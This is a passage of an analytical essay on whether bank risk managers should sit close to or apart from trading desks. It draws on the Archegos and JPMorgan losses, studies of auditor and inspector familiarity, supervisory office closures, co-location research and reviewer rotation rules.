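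The desk team's previous head had died in an accident that February. The business filled the post with a manager who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on the swap trading platform, had covered Archegos as a client and had never worked in risk. The team had also become less experienced. In January 2017 its American branch had two managing directors and three vice presidents. Four years later it had one of each, along with two more junior associates. The analyst who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients, compared with 15 to 20 in an earlier job in client services.

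The independent risk function had lost experienced staff too. Of the 94 managing directors it had across the bank in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021. The bank filled most of the vacancies by promoting its own staff. A colleague in Europe said the American credit team had far fewer resources than other teams for dealing with urgent problems.

Understaffing can explain the credit team's slow replies, but its senior staff also began to argue the business's case. In October 2020 the team asked the bank's British risk officers to temporarily raise Archegos's British limit. It argued that a sudden increase in margins could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship", and the senior officer approved the request without comment. In January 2021 the team lowered Archegos's credit rating, yet recommended raising the limit on potential exposure from $20 million to $50 million, although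 the bank's guidance for clients with that rating was $10 million. It also doubled the stress-test limit.

After losing $214 million on Malachite, a fund that had earned it less than $7 million, Credit Suisse created a committee of senior business and risk managers. Archegos, which had the same credit analyst as Malachite, was one of the first clients on the agenda when the committee met in September 2020. One member told the investigators that the committee had no "teeth". It set no deadline for bringing Archegos back within its limits and did not discuss the client again for more than five months.

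By February 2021 the credit team was asking for $1 billion more in margin. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", asked Archegos for $750 million instead and got $500 million. Software engineers told the head of the desk team that the rules already governing Archegos's ordinary share purchases would require another $3 billion if applied to its swaps. The investigators found no evidence that the credit team was told this figure. The head of the desk team instead had an analyst draw up milder rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal.

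The committee met about Archegos again on 8 March. It knew that the client's positions were worth $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest swap client. If Archegos made no progress on the new rules by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for only $250 million more in collateral. Between 11 and 19 March, with the approval of both risk teams, the bank paid out $2.4 billion in collateral at Archegos's request. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer did not recall hearing about Archegos before 24 March, two days before the default.

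Closeness explains part of this. The head of the desk team worked for the business and had a long relationship with the client, and the investigators concluded that the business tended to take Archegos's side. But that relationship began in a sales job, so the case is weak evidence on whether working beside traders gradually changes a risk manager's outlook. The team's analyst for Archegos, who also worked inside the business, had pushed for a formula that would have required more margin for one-sided bets.

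The credit team had its own reporting line and could refuse trades that would exceed the limit on potential exposure. It failed to use this power, and traders placed orders without checking whether Archegos was over its limit. Junior credit staff raised concerns, but their superiors did not support them with any urgency, and the team's independence had not given senior staff much will to object.

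The bank's board commissioned the investigation and had an interest in blaming people below it. Still, the emails and dated limit breaches make the main sequence of events hard to dispute. Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse dismissed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay. The bank punished both business and risk staff.

### What the two cases have in common

| | JPMorgan, 2012 | Credit Suisse, 2020–2021 |
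|---|---|---|
| Who was close | The Chief Investment Office's own risk managers | The desk team, whose head reported to the business |
| Who was separate | The firm-wide risk function and the model reviewers | The credit team |
| Who had the facts | The office's risk managers knew the trades; the firm-wide function knew of many breaches | Both teams knew of the breaches; each also had details that the other lacked |
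| Who could stop the trade | The head of the office, who did so in March 2012; the bank's top management and chief risk officer, by enforcing limits | The business, by raising margins or ending swaps; the credit team, by refusing trades over the limit |

At both banks, when a limit was breached, risk staff close to the business supported a measure that gave a lower figure, and separate risk staff accepted it. JPMorgan's new model had a technical justification, and the desk team at Credit Suisse argued that a milder shock suited shares the bank could sell quickly. Either argument might have been reasonable if no limit had been breached, but the breaches should have made the reviewers more suspicious.

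The position of the risk staff close to the desk seems to have mattered more at JPMorgan than at Credit Suisse. Some of JPMorgan's risk managers felt unable to challenge the business, so a stronger reporting line to the firm-wide risk function might have helped them. Credit Suisse already had an independent credit team, where a junior analyst understood the problem and said so. Moving the desk's risk staff out of the business would have removed one source of excuses for Archegos, but the credit team's senior managers would still have had to insist on higher margins and accept that the client might leave.

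### Why failures alone cannot settle the question

Neither these cases nor UBS's can show whether risk staff work better close to the desk or separate from it, because investigators write long reports only after large losses. Suppose 160 trading desks have embedded risk staff, 40 have separate staff, and all face similar risks. If 2.5% of the first group and 5% of the second suffer a disaster, there will be four disasters with embedded staff and two with separate staff. Someone who read only those six reports would blame embedding, although in this example it halves the rate of disaster.

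Prevention is also harder to see when risk staff are close to the business, because a conversation that talks a trader out of an idea usually leaves no record. Even at Credit Suisse, the swap desk repeatedly refused to trade certain shares with Archegos at the existing margins in September 2020. If such refusals had driven Archegos to another bank, no lawyers would have searched the emails, and outsiders would never have learned that people in the business had prevented the loss.

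Comparing banks that faced the same danger would be more informative. Archegos had swaps or loans from several other large banks, and according to Bloomberg, Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street counterparts. Researchers would need to know where each bank's risk staff worked, who appraised them and when they first demanded more margin to learn anything about placement from that difference. They would also have to allow for how much each bank had lent and how quickly it sold its shares. Routine audits and inspections avoid part of this problem, because reviewers record what they find whether or not a disaster follows.

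## Does long contact soften a reviewer's judgment?

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) warns in its international code of ethics that a long or close relationship can make an accountant too sympathetic to a client or employer, or "too accepting of their work". The code calls this the familiarity threat. The warning covers employers as well as clients, so it also applies to accountants who check their own colleagues. One of the code's examples is an accountant with a long association with people who influence business decisions. The code binds only accountants, but a risk manager who has spent years beside the same traders is in much the same position.

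IESBA lists familiarity separately from four other threats. Self-interest concerns money, intimidation concerns pressure such as the threat of dismissal, self-review means judging one's own earlier work, and advocacy means promoting an employer's position too far. One situation can create several threats. The most senior risk manager at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, for example, worked close to the traders and answered mainly to their boss. Independent pay and appraisal would have reduced the self-interest and intimidation threats, but not the familiarity.

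### Sympathy, shared assumptions and less checking

Suppose a trader values some hard-to-sell bonds at more than the price of the last sale, and a risk manager who has worked with the trader for three years accepts the figure. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Liking and loyalty.** The risk manager sees that the price is too high but lets it pass to avoid causing trouble for a friend.
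- **Shared assumptions.** The risk manager sees the price and thinks it reasonable, because everyone on the desk says the last sale was a fluke.
- **Less checking.** The trader's prices have always been right, so the risk manager no longer looks at them.

A risk manager who accepts a desk's price out of loyalty would probably object to the same price on another desk. One who shares the desk's assumptions would accept it there too. One who has stopped checking might object at once if someone pointed to the figure.

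Checking less is often sensible, because reviewers have limited time and should spend most of it where they have found the most faults. The danger is that the trader may learn what the risk manager no longer checks.

### One concession at a time

Reviewers may not notice that they are becoming more lenient. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that unconscious bias is far more common among auditors than deliberate corruption. They use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual build-up of pressures that slant a professional's conclusions. In their example, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor endorses accounting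 that clearly breaks the rules, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and client are hiding what they did.

The example is hypothetical, and by the end the auditor has become aware of the problem. It also depends less on affection than on the auditor's wish to defend past decisions, and a new auditor would have none to defend. The same could happen with trading limits. A risk manager who let a desk exceed its limit by 5% in January and refuses 10% in March will have to explain why 5% was acceptable.

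Moore and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. This may apply to risk managers, who spend much of their time approving or refusing other people's proposals. Other studies suggest that people who have to justify themselves to a powerful audience whose views they know tend to move towards those views before deciding, and to look for reasons to support the decision afterwards.

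Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. The group, which was at a distance from the client, disagreed with how the firm was handling the account, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations.

Bias may develop without long contact. In the experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), being affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer influenced people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. If affiliation alone is enough, a risk manager could start to see trades as the desk does soon after joining it.

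### Returning auditors in factories

Many companies pay auditors to check whether the factories that supply them obey a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, fire safety and wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the records of one of the world's largest firms in this business to analyse 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. In about 15% of the audits, at least one auditor had audited the same factory before.

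The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as industry and country. They also adjusted for the order of the audits, because factories tend to correct problems after an auditor finds them. A factory's second audit produced about 0.9 fewer violations than its first. After these and other adjustments, teams with a returning auditor reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. The auditing firm said it assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, so it probably did not send returning auditors to factories that were already improving.

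The effect of a returning auditor is small. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did, a difference about twice as large. Each extra training course that the team's best-trained member had taken added about 0.14 reported violations, so two courses would roughly cancel out the effect of a returning auditor. Teams with longer experience at the auditing firm also reported more violations, although the gain shrank as experience grew. Auditors therefore seem to have become more attentive with experience of auditing, but slightly less attentive with experience of one particular factory.

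Short and colleagues could not tell which mechanism caused the drop. They had expected returning auditors to focus on the areas they had highlighted before and to come to share the factory managers' point of view. Several managers of auditing firms told them that sending the same auditor back could speed up an audit, because the auditor already knew the site and the staff. A faster audit could mean that the auditor checks less, or only that the auditor wastes less time.

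It is also hard to tell from the number of reported violations whether a reviewer has become more lenient. Suppose a factory has ten violations and the auditor reports 65% of them, or 6.5 on average. If later reports average 6.2, the factory may have improved slightly, to about 9.5 violations, or it may still have ten, of which the auditor now reports only 62%. The adjustments for each factory and for the order of audits reduce this problem but don't remove it. For example, a factory may first fix whatever its last auditor complained about. If that auditor returns, they will find less to report than a new auditor with other priorities, even if both look equally hard.

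### Repeat inspections and product recalls

A better test compares the reviewer's verdict with a later event that the reviewer does not control. If a plant receives a good report and then recalls a faulty product, the inspector may have missed something. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, applied this test to medical device plants. They matched 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with 2,863 recalls over seven years. The recalls came from 2,244 plants, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the association that published the study.

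An inspection can end with no action, a request for voluntary changes or official action by the agency. Across all the inspections, these results helped predict recalls. In one statistical model in the study's online appendix, plants that needed no action had a recall risk about a third lower than plants that faced official action. This difference shrank each time the same investigator came back. At the estimated rate, it would disappear after two or three further visits.

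The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the result of the inspection.

| Investigator's visit to the plant | Number of inspections | Inspections where the same investigator had also made the plant's previous one | Recall risk compared with a first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | None | Baseline |
| Second | 1,285 | 914 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 143 | 57% higher |

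Only 114 inspections were fourth or later visits. The large increase for third visits is based on 171 inspections, less than 4% of the total, so the figure for second visits is more reliable.

The researchers found no sign that a plant's previous inspection result affected how often the same investigator returned. This counts against the objection that the FDA sent the same investigator back to troubled plants, which would have had more recalls anyway. The increase in risk appeared both in routine inspections and in those that checked compliance, and it remained when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between investigators. Investigators with more visits to a site were more common at plants whose devices needed the FDA's premarket approval. The researchers adjusted for this, but other differences between the plants may remain.

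When an investigator inspected a plant several times in a row, each further visit was associated with a recall risk roughly a fifth higher. When another investigator had inspected the plant in between, the returning investigator's experience was associated with a risk about 40% lower. Knowing the plant was therefore not harmful in itself. Perhaps the colleague's visit gave the returning investigator a new view of the plant, or kept its managers from getting used to one person's habits. This finding comes from only 423 inspections, so it is more tentative than the overall pattern.

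Returning investigators did not become noticeably less likely to recommend official action, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest drop. If they had mainly grown fond of the managers, they would probably have recommended it less often. Plants with a higher recall risk should, if anything, have faced official action more often, so the investigators may have missed problems that were getting worse.

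Siemsen suggested in the press release that familiarity between managers and a repeat investigator may let the plant relax its standards. Unlike the three mechanisms above, this one begins with the people under review. A trading desk could relax its standards in the same way if it learned which questions its risk manager always asks and prepared answers only to those.

Recalls are an imperfect measure, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. But that would explain the result only if companies became more careful as the same investigator kept returning. Ball and colleagues estimated that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year and cost $800,000 in extra travel. The estimate extrapolates from past inspections, and the FDA had not tested the policy in an experiment.

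### Supervisors who work with the same banks

Some bank supervisors deal with the same bank for years, so they resemble embedded risk staff more than occasional inspectors. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described staff who deferred too much to banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One person told him of seeing "capture" set in within three weeks on the job. Three weeks is too short for long friendships to form, and fear of one's own superiors has little to do with familiarity with a bank. The report relied on interviews, so it could not measure how much each problem mattered.

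Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to directly measure one mechanism, supervisors' identification with the financial sector. They surveyed supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch authority for financial markets, asking whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult and whether they said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. Supervisors who identified more strongly with the sector reported somewhat worse performance in their own jobs. Those who had previously worked in the sector for longer also identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so earlier work there accounted for about 3% of the variation in identification.

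The study supports the idea that people can adopt the outlook of those they check, but it is weak evidence about long contact. Veltrop and de Haan measured years of earlier employment in the sector, not years spent supervising the same bank. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not use actual appraisals, so they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on general matters such as completing assigned duties. A lenient supervisor who finished all the paperwork could still score well.

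The link between identification and poorer performance disappeared among those who felt strong ties to supervision as a profession. A risk manager on a trading desk might similarly benefit from regular contact with other risk managers.

Comparing what different supervisors do at the same bank avoids relying on self-reports. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* compares federal and state supervisors, who by law take turns at certain American banks at fixed intervals. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Differences between banks cannot easily explain the gap, because neither banks nor supervisors can choose who examines a bank in a given period. However, federal and state agencies differ in many ways besides how close they are to the banks, and the study does not compare supervisors by how long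 they have dealt with a bank.

Recent evidence also counts against the idea that contact generally blinds supervisors. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, show that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy and play an important part in making troubled banks recognise losses. Supervisors can still be too slow with a bank that is merely weak, or act too gently on a danger they have correctly identified. Long contact can also help. Bhat, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning*, show that American banks set aside more money for bad loans the longer the same audit partner stayed, possibly because the partner had learned more about the client.

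Officials still treat long contact as a danger. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, urged the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank supervisor, to consider rotating certain case managers. It warned that leaving them in place "could compromise their independence", according to Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026). The office's 2024 study had found that the FDIC generally followed its guidance on telling selected banks about its concerns, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The recommendation is therefore a precaution and does not measure how much judgement softens over time.

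### A test for risk staff inside firms

A factory auditor may meet the managers for a few days at a time, but an embedded risk manager sees the traders every day and works for the same employer. The extra contact could make familiarity more harmful than it is for inspectors by increasing sympathy, or less harmful by giving the risk manager more chances to notice when something changes.

Staff continuity has some value inside banks. In *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025) found that Brazilian banks with higher staff turnover between 2003 and 2019 had smaller buffers against losses and faster loan growth. The effects were stronger when experienced staff left and when the turnover was among loan officers. Loan officers produce much of the information that risk staff rely on, but they are not reviewers, so the study cannot show whether a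 bank should keep the same risk manager on a desk.

A bank could test this itself. Suppose it has 60 trading desks and each year picks 20 by lottery to receive a new risk manager, while keeping pay and reporting lines the same everywhere. Without the lottery, the bank might leave risk managers in place where relations are good and replace them after a loss. The bank could then compare desks that have new risk managers with otherwise similar desks that have long-serving ones.

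Counting how often each group objected to trades would not be enough, for the same reason that counting factory violations is not. A long-serving risk manager may object less because the desk has learned to propose better trades. The bank could therefore ask a risk manager from another desk to judge a sample of the same proposals, without seeing the first answer. It could also test the three mechanisms separately:

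- To test for loyalty, it could show risk managers similar proposals from their own desk and from an unfamiliar one, and see whether they were more lenient towards their own.
- To test for shared assumptions, it could ask them to estimate the loss from a shock before they saw the desk's figure, and check whether long-serving risk managers gave estimates closer to the desk's.
- To test whether they had stopped checking, it could put harmless errors into routine reports and record who found them.

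The first comparison could be misleading, because a risk manager may have good reason to trust a desk he or she knows well. Having independent reviewers judge the same proposals would help separate justified trust from loyalty.

A single bank could detect only a large effect this way. Suppose new risk managers object to 10% of proposals and long-serving ones to 9.6%, the same 4% relative drop as in the factory audits. By a standard formula, the bank would need nearly 90,000 proposals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate fell to 7%, it would need about 1,400 in each group. Both figures would be higher in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

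The bank would also need a later event, like the recalls, that shows whether the risk manager was right. Large trading losses are too rare for this. A more useful measure would be how often positions the risk manager approved lost more than was estimated at the time of approval. Such losses happen often enough to compare desks within a year or two, and most are too small for anyone to investigate otherwise.

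## What does distance cost in information and influence?

A bank can protect a risk manager's judgement by limiting contact with the desk, but the risk manager then learns less about the desk. Some facts are easy to put in a report, such as the size of a position or the number of borrowers who have missed a payment. Others, which researchers call soft information, reach only people who are there to notice them. In *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage give as examples a bank's attitude to risk, the quality of its executives and the state of the local economy.

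Informal information often reveals a problem before reports do. Suppose a lending team loses its most careful member in January and begins to accept weaker borrowers in February. A risk manager down the corridor may hear about it the same week. The borrowers start missing payments the following winter, and the losses appear in the accounts in the spring. For about a year the reports are accurate but not alarming, because they record the results of decisions and the trouble began with a change in the people making them. The business also writes many of the reports, and banks have considerable discretion over how much to set aside for loans that may go bad.

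Informal information, such as rumour, may be wrong, and nobody can add up impressions from forty desks. But even a timely warning in a report may change nothing, as when UBS's own bond researchers published their doubts about subprime loans.

### When bank supervisors move further away

The OCC supervises American national banks from more than 60 field offices and occasionally closes some of them. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) used these closures to study how banks behave when their supervisors are farther away. They took the office addresses for 1984 to 2014 from the OCC's internal telephone directories, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017). The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, so the closures had little to do with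 the health of the small office's banks. The researchers compared these banks with others in the same metropolitan area at the same time.

After an OCC office closed, the affected banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7% relative to the others, so a bank with capital worth 8% of its assets would drop to about 7.7%. The ratio fell because the banks paid out 10% more in dividends than similar banks did, not because they lost money. In an earlier presentation, Gopalan and colleagues (2017) showed that the gap opened about a year after the closure and lasted more than four years. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no such change, and banks near a newly opened office raised their capital. More of the affected banks failed two to three years later, though that estimate is only borderline significant in the strictest comparison.

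The result is odd because the OCC's headquarters could see every bank's capital ratio in its regular filings. It is harder to tell from the filings how much capital a particular bank's loans require, and local supervisors often demanded far more than the legal minimum. With distance, the OCC seems to have lost the knowledge it needed to interpret those ratios. The effect also grew with the extra driving time to the new office, although in the strictest comparison this held for only one size group of banks.

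Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage studied 11 office closures by three federal bank supervisors between 2004 and 2011, comparing small banks in the same county that answered to different offices. Banks whose supervisory office closed increased lending by 6–10%, especially riskier kinds such as commercial property loans, and the changes were larger where the new office was further away. These banks also set aside less money for bad loans, and did so later. Those whose office closed before the 2008–09 crisis were more likely to fail during it.

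Both studies bear on the fear that supervisors come to side with the banks they oversee. If nearness had mainly made supervisors lenient, the banks should have become safer when the office closed, but they became riskier. European evidence points the other way. In late 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest banks from national authorities, and these banks then cut their lending and borrowing compared with other banks. Lim and colleagues suggest that very large banks depend less on local conditions and that a central supervisor can better stop them from exploiting differences between countries. The change also replaced one supervisor with another, so it does not isolate the effect of distance.

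### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

A supervisor's move in 1983 had a much larger effect, mostly because so many of its staff resigned. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans, in five states from New Mexico to Mississippi. It moved to Dallas that September, a few months after getting permission. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) report in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than go, which left two field agents to watch almost 500 thrifts. Examinations fell by 28%, and most of those that still took place lasted part of a day instead of several days.

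Thrifts in the district then put more of their money into risky property loans than thrifts elsewhere. The share of their assets in such loans rose by about 3.5 percentage points more on average, and by over 7 points more by the end of 1985. Similar commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not make the same shift.

These thrifts had lost most of their supervision, not just a nearby office. The move brought the supervisor's headquarters closer to many thrifts in Texas. If distance had been the main cause of the extra risk, Texan thrifts should have taken on less of it than others in the district, but Kandrac and Schlusche found no difference. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), therefore describes the shock as a cut in oversight.

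The case still bears on informal information because the reviewers who resigned were the supervisors, who visited the thrifts, assessed their managers and pressed their boards for corrections. The district's examiners checked the thrifts' books for technical compliance and had no authority to judge what a loan was worth. Some paperwork continued to arrive after most of the people who could act on it had left.

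In early 1986 other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive inspections. The rise in risky lending stopped, and the inspections led to more than 500 criminal referrals. The visitors had no informal knowledge of the thrifts, which suggests that enough reviewers with time and authority can make up for much of what they don't know about a place, at least when the abuses are flagrant.

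### Contact inside one organisation

Risk staff usually sit metres from the business, but contact falls off quickly even over that range. Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, report that the chance of two engineers communicating regularly falls with the square of the distance between their workstations. If 20% of pairs sitting 10 metres apart talked regularly, about 5% of pairs 20 metres apart would. Claudel, Massaro and colleagues (2017), in *An exploration of collaborative scientific production at MIT through spatial organization*, studied a decade of papers and patents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found that collaboration declined with distance in a similar way, even between people from different departments. Both patterns could partly arise because people who already work together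 get offices near each other.

The pandemic removed that doubt by sending everyone home at once. In *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) tracked the emails of 2,834 MIT researchers before and after the campus closed on 23 March 2020. They counted weak ties, which are links between people with no other contacts in common and which carry news between groups. The number of new weak ties dropped by 38.7%. The lasting loss was among researchers from different labs whose offices were within 150 metres of each other. Those further apart showed no significant change, presumably because they had rarely met by chance. Weak ties partly recovered when people returned for up to three days a week. A risk manager who works on the traders' floor but belongs to another department is to them much like a researcher in the lab next door.

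Code review at a large online retailer comes closer to what risk staff do, because engineers there must have colleagues check their programs before release. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) compared teams in one building with teams split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. While the offices were open, engineers on the single-building teams received 23.9% more comments on each program, a lead of about 1.9 comments. When everyone began working from home, the lead shrank by about 1.5 comments, which implies that sitting together had raised feedback by 18.3%. A disproportionate share of the lost comments were helpful ones. Being ten minutes' walk apart reduced feedback as much as being several states apart. Even one distant colleague reduced feedback among teammates who still sat together, probably because the whole team then met by video.

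Nearness did not make these reviewers less critical, since they commented more. But the reviewer and the engineer usually both wanted a program that works, and comments were valuable mostly for what they taught. The extra feedback also came entirely from members of the same team. Feedback from other colleagues did not fall with distance, so a desk nearby may not be enough for a risk manager who belongs to a different unit.

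For *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration*, Bernstein and Turban (2018) fitted 100 employees on one floor of a company's headquarters with sensors that recorded face-to-face conversation. Two people on the same team talked for about 41 minutes more over the study period than two people on different teams. Each extra metre between their desks reduced conversation by only 0.07 minutes, or about three and a half minutes over 50 metres. When the company replaced its cubicles with open tables, employees talked face to face about 70% less and sent more email. Seating risk managers in full view of a trading desk may therefore do little to increase conversation if the traders don't regard them as colleagues.

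### Inspecting by video

The pandemic also forced many inspectors to work remotely, but poor records left little usable evidence of how much a visit adds. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, received 15% more complaints between February and October 2020 than in a comparable period and carried out 50% fewer inspections, most of them remote, according to AIHA's *Office of Inspector General Recommends OSHA Action on COVID-19 Inspections* (2021). The agency did not record which inspections were remote, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Worksite complaints increased, while OSHA inspections fell* (2021), so nobody could compare them with inspections done in person. An inspector general told the agency to start recording this, and IPM Newsroom's *DOL Watchdog* reports that it agreed.

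Raw figures can make it look as if fewer visits find more problems. The share of FDA drug-plant inspections that called for official action roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, from 14% for American plants and 9% for foreign ones. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that the likely reason is that the agency chose worse plants, since those it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a record of problems. A bank would see the same rise if its risk staff visited only the troublesome desks.

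A fairer comparison comes from Maricopa County, Arizona, where from May 2020 health inspectors used video calls to check kitchens serving vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes, and kept visiting most other food businesses. For five violations that inspectors could test for either way, video inspections found 53% fewer than visits did, measured against earlier levels. Much of the drop probably came from scheduling the calls in advance, which let staff fix problems beforehand. Unannounced calls would avoid that part of the loss, but a risk manager who sat on the trading floor and asked questions only at a fixed weekly meeting would still miss problems for the same reason.

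### Advice that arrives after the purchase

Late information also weakens the advice based on it. Suppose a trader is thinking of buying bonds that should earn $1 million, and a risk manager puts the expected loss at $2.5 million. Before the purchase, advice not to buy is easy to take, because buying would leave the bank $1.5 million worse off on average. A day later the desk owns the bonds, and selling them quickly would cost $2 million. Keeping them would still cost $1.5 million on average, so even a trader who accepts all the risk manager's figures should now keep them. A trader who would have to admit a mistake by selling has a further reason to keep them.

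The evidence that people get advice earlier when advisers are nearby is indirect. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found that banks earned less for the risk they took after their supervisor's office closed, and they attribute this partly to the loss of advice that supervisors had given in person. But badly chosen risks would produce the same figures without any loss of advice. The retailer's engineers provide a better clue. Those who sat near their teammates asked more follow-up questions and sought comments from more people, and many preferred to ask for a review in person, for instance at the short daily team meeting. People consult whoever is nearby, and a reviewer whom nobody consults can usually object only afterwards. Tools like Saxon Bank's quarterly risk reports let risk staff influence managers from another floor, but a quarterly report can't guide a trade that a desk will make this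 afternoon.

### What applies to risk staff in a single firm

The office closures are weaker evidence for embedding than they look. In Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage's sample, the affected banks were on average 96 kilometres from their supervisor's office before it closed. The supervisor paid and managed the examiners both before and after the closure, so the comparison is between independent examiners who visit from fairly near and those who visit from further away. It supports placing risk staff beside the business if the risk function manages and pays them, but not if the head of the desk does.

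The size of the effect does not carry over to a bank's risk staff either. They can see positions every day in the trading system, whereas a small bank's supervisor relies on quarterly filings between visits, so risk staff lose less reported information by keeping their distance. But a trading position changes much faster than a book of property loans, so a hint that arrives a week late is more harmful. The finding that short distances matter is more applicable, since it comes from inside single organisations. However, it is based on comments, emails and minutes of conversation, and a risk manager can talk to a trader every day without ever changing a decision.

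A bank could find out more by recording when a risk manager first heard of each large position, when they first objected to it, and when the desk committed itself. At its next office move, it could randomly seat half its risk managers beside their desks and half a ten-minute walk away, keeping reporting lines, pay and data the same for everyone. If the nearby group heard of trades earlier, but objections raised before the desk committed itself succeeded equally often in both groups, distance would only be delaying information. The bank could recover much of the lost time by sending the distant risk managers to the desks' morning meetings. If the nearby group also won more of the arguments it started in time, the traders would be giving weight to the person as well as the argument, and attending meetings would not replace that. The bank would have to start recording before the move, because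 few people can say months later which day they first heard of a trade.

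## Do rotation, secondment and tenure limits solve the problem?

An organisation can let reviewers work close to a team for a few years and then move them before they come to share the team's outlook. Regulators in several industries have required this for decades, and their limits now range from five to ten years. They set those limits with little evidence about how long reviewers stay independent. Studies of handovers suggest that time limits help partly because reviewers take more care when they know someone else will soon read their files.

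### The limits now in force

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. These resident inspectors have an office on the site and attend the operator's routine meetings. They also inspect at night and at weekends, at times the plant's staff should not be able to predict. The NRC pays and manages them, so they do not depend on the plant even though they work there.

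The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, limits an inspector to ten years at one site, and a promotion there does not restart the count. The agency needs special approval to move an inspector within the first four years, a rule that protects the knowledge the inspector has built up. Inspectors do not normally return to a plant they have left, although a regional administrator can allow it after four years in other postings.

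The NRC may post a resident inspector's successor up to 12 months before the incumbent leaves. Its instructions, *Senior Resident and Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2019), ask the two to spend at least a week together at the plant and give the newcomer 60 days to complete a checklist. The newcomer reads two years of inspection reports, goes through open allegations with a more senior colleague and meets the plant's managers. For certain plants that handle nuclear fuel, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets a goal of about three months of overlap, but notes that this is often impractical when someone leaves suddenly.

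Some American bank examiners also work inside the institutions they check. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), the OCC moves the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years. American Banker reports that the Federal Reserve has a five-year rule for comparable staff. The FDIC has no such rule for the case managers of large banks, though it rotates the examiners who lead examinations. At a small bank, no one may lead more than two examinations in a row.

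Under these rules, only the person in charge moves, so the rest of the team can stay and pass on what they know. At the OCC, other staff also review examination findings before the bank receives the final conclusions. In 2024 GAO argued that rotating the main decision-makers reduces the influence of any one employee, which would be useful even if long contact with a bank did not make examiners lenient.

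Auditors of listed companies have the most elaborate tenure limits. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave after five years and stay away for five. Other partners with a significant part in the audit may stay for seven years and return after two. In the European Union, the main partners on the audit of a listed company, bank or insurer must leave after seven years and stay away for three. The whole audit firm must normally leave after ten years, although member states can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms share it. When the firm changes, the outgoing auditor must give its successor access to its earlier reports to the audit committee.

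| Reviewer | Longest stay | What carries knowledge across the change |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | 10 years | Overlap with the successor, a checklist and a second inspector on site |
| Lead examiner of a large US bank (OCC), and comparable Federal Reserve staff | 5 years | The rest of the examination team |
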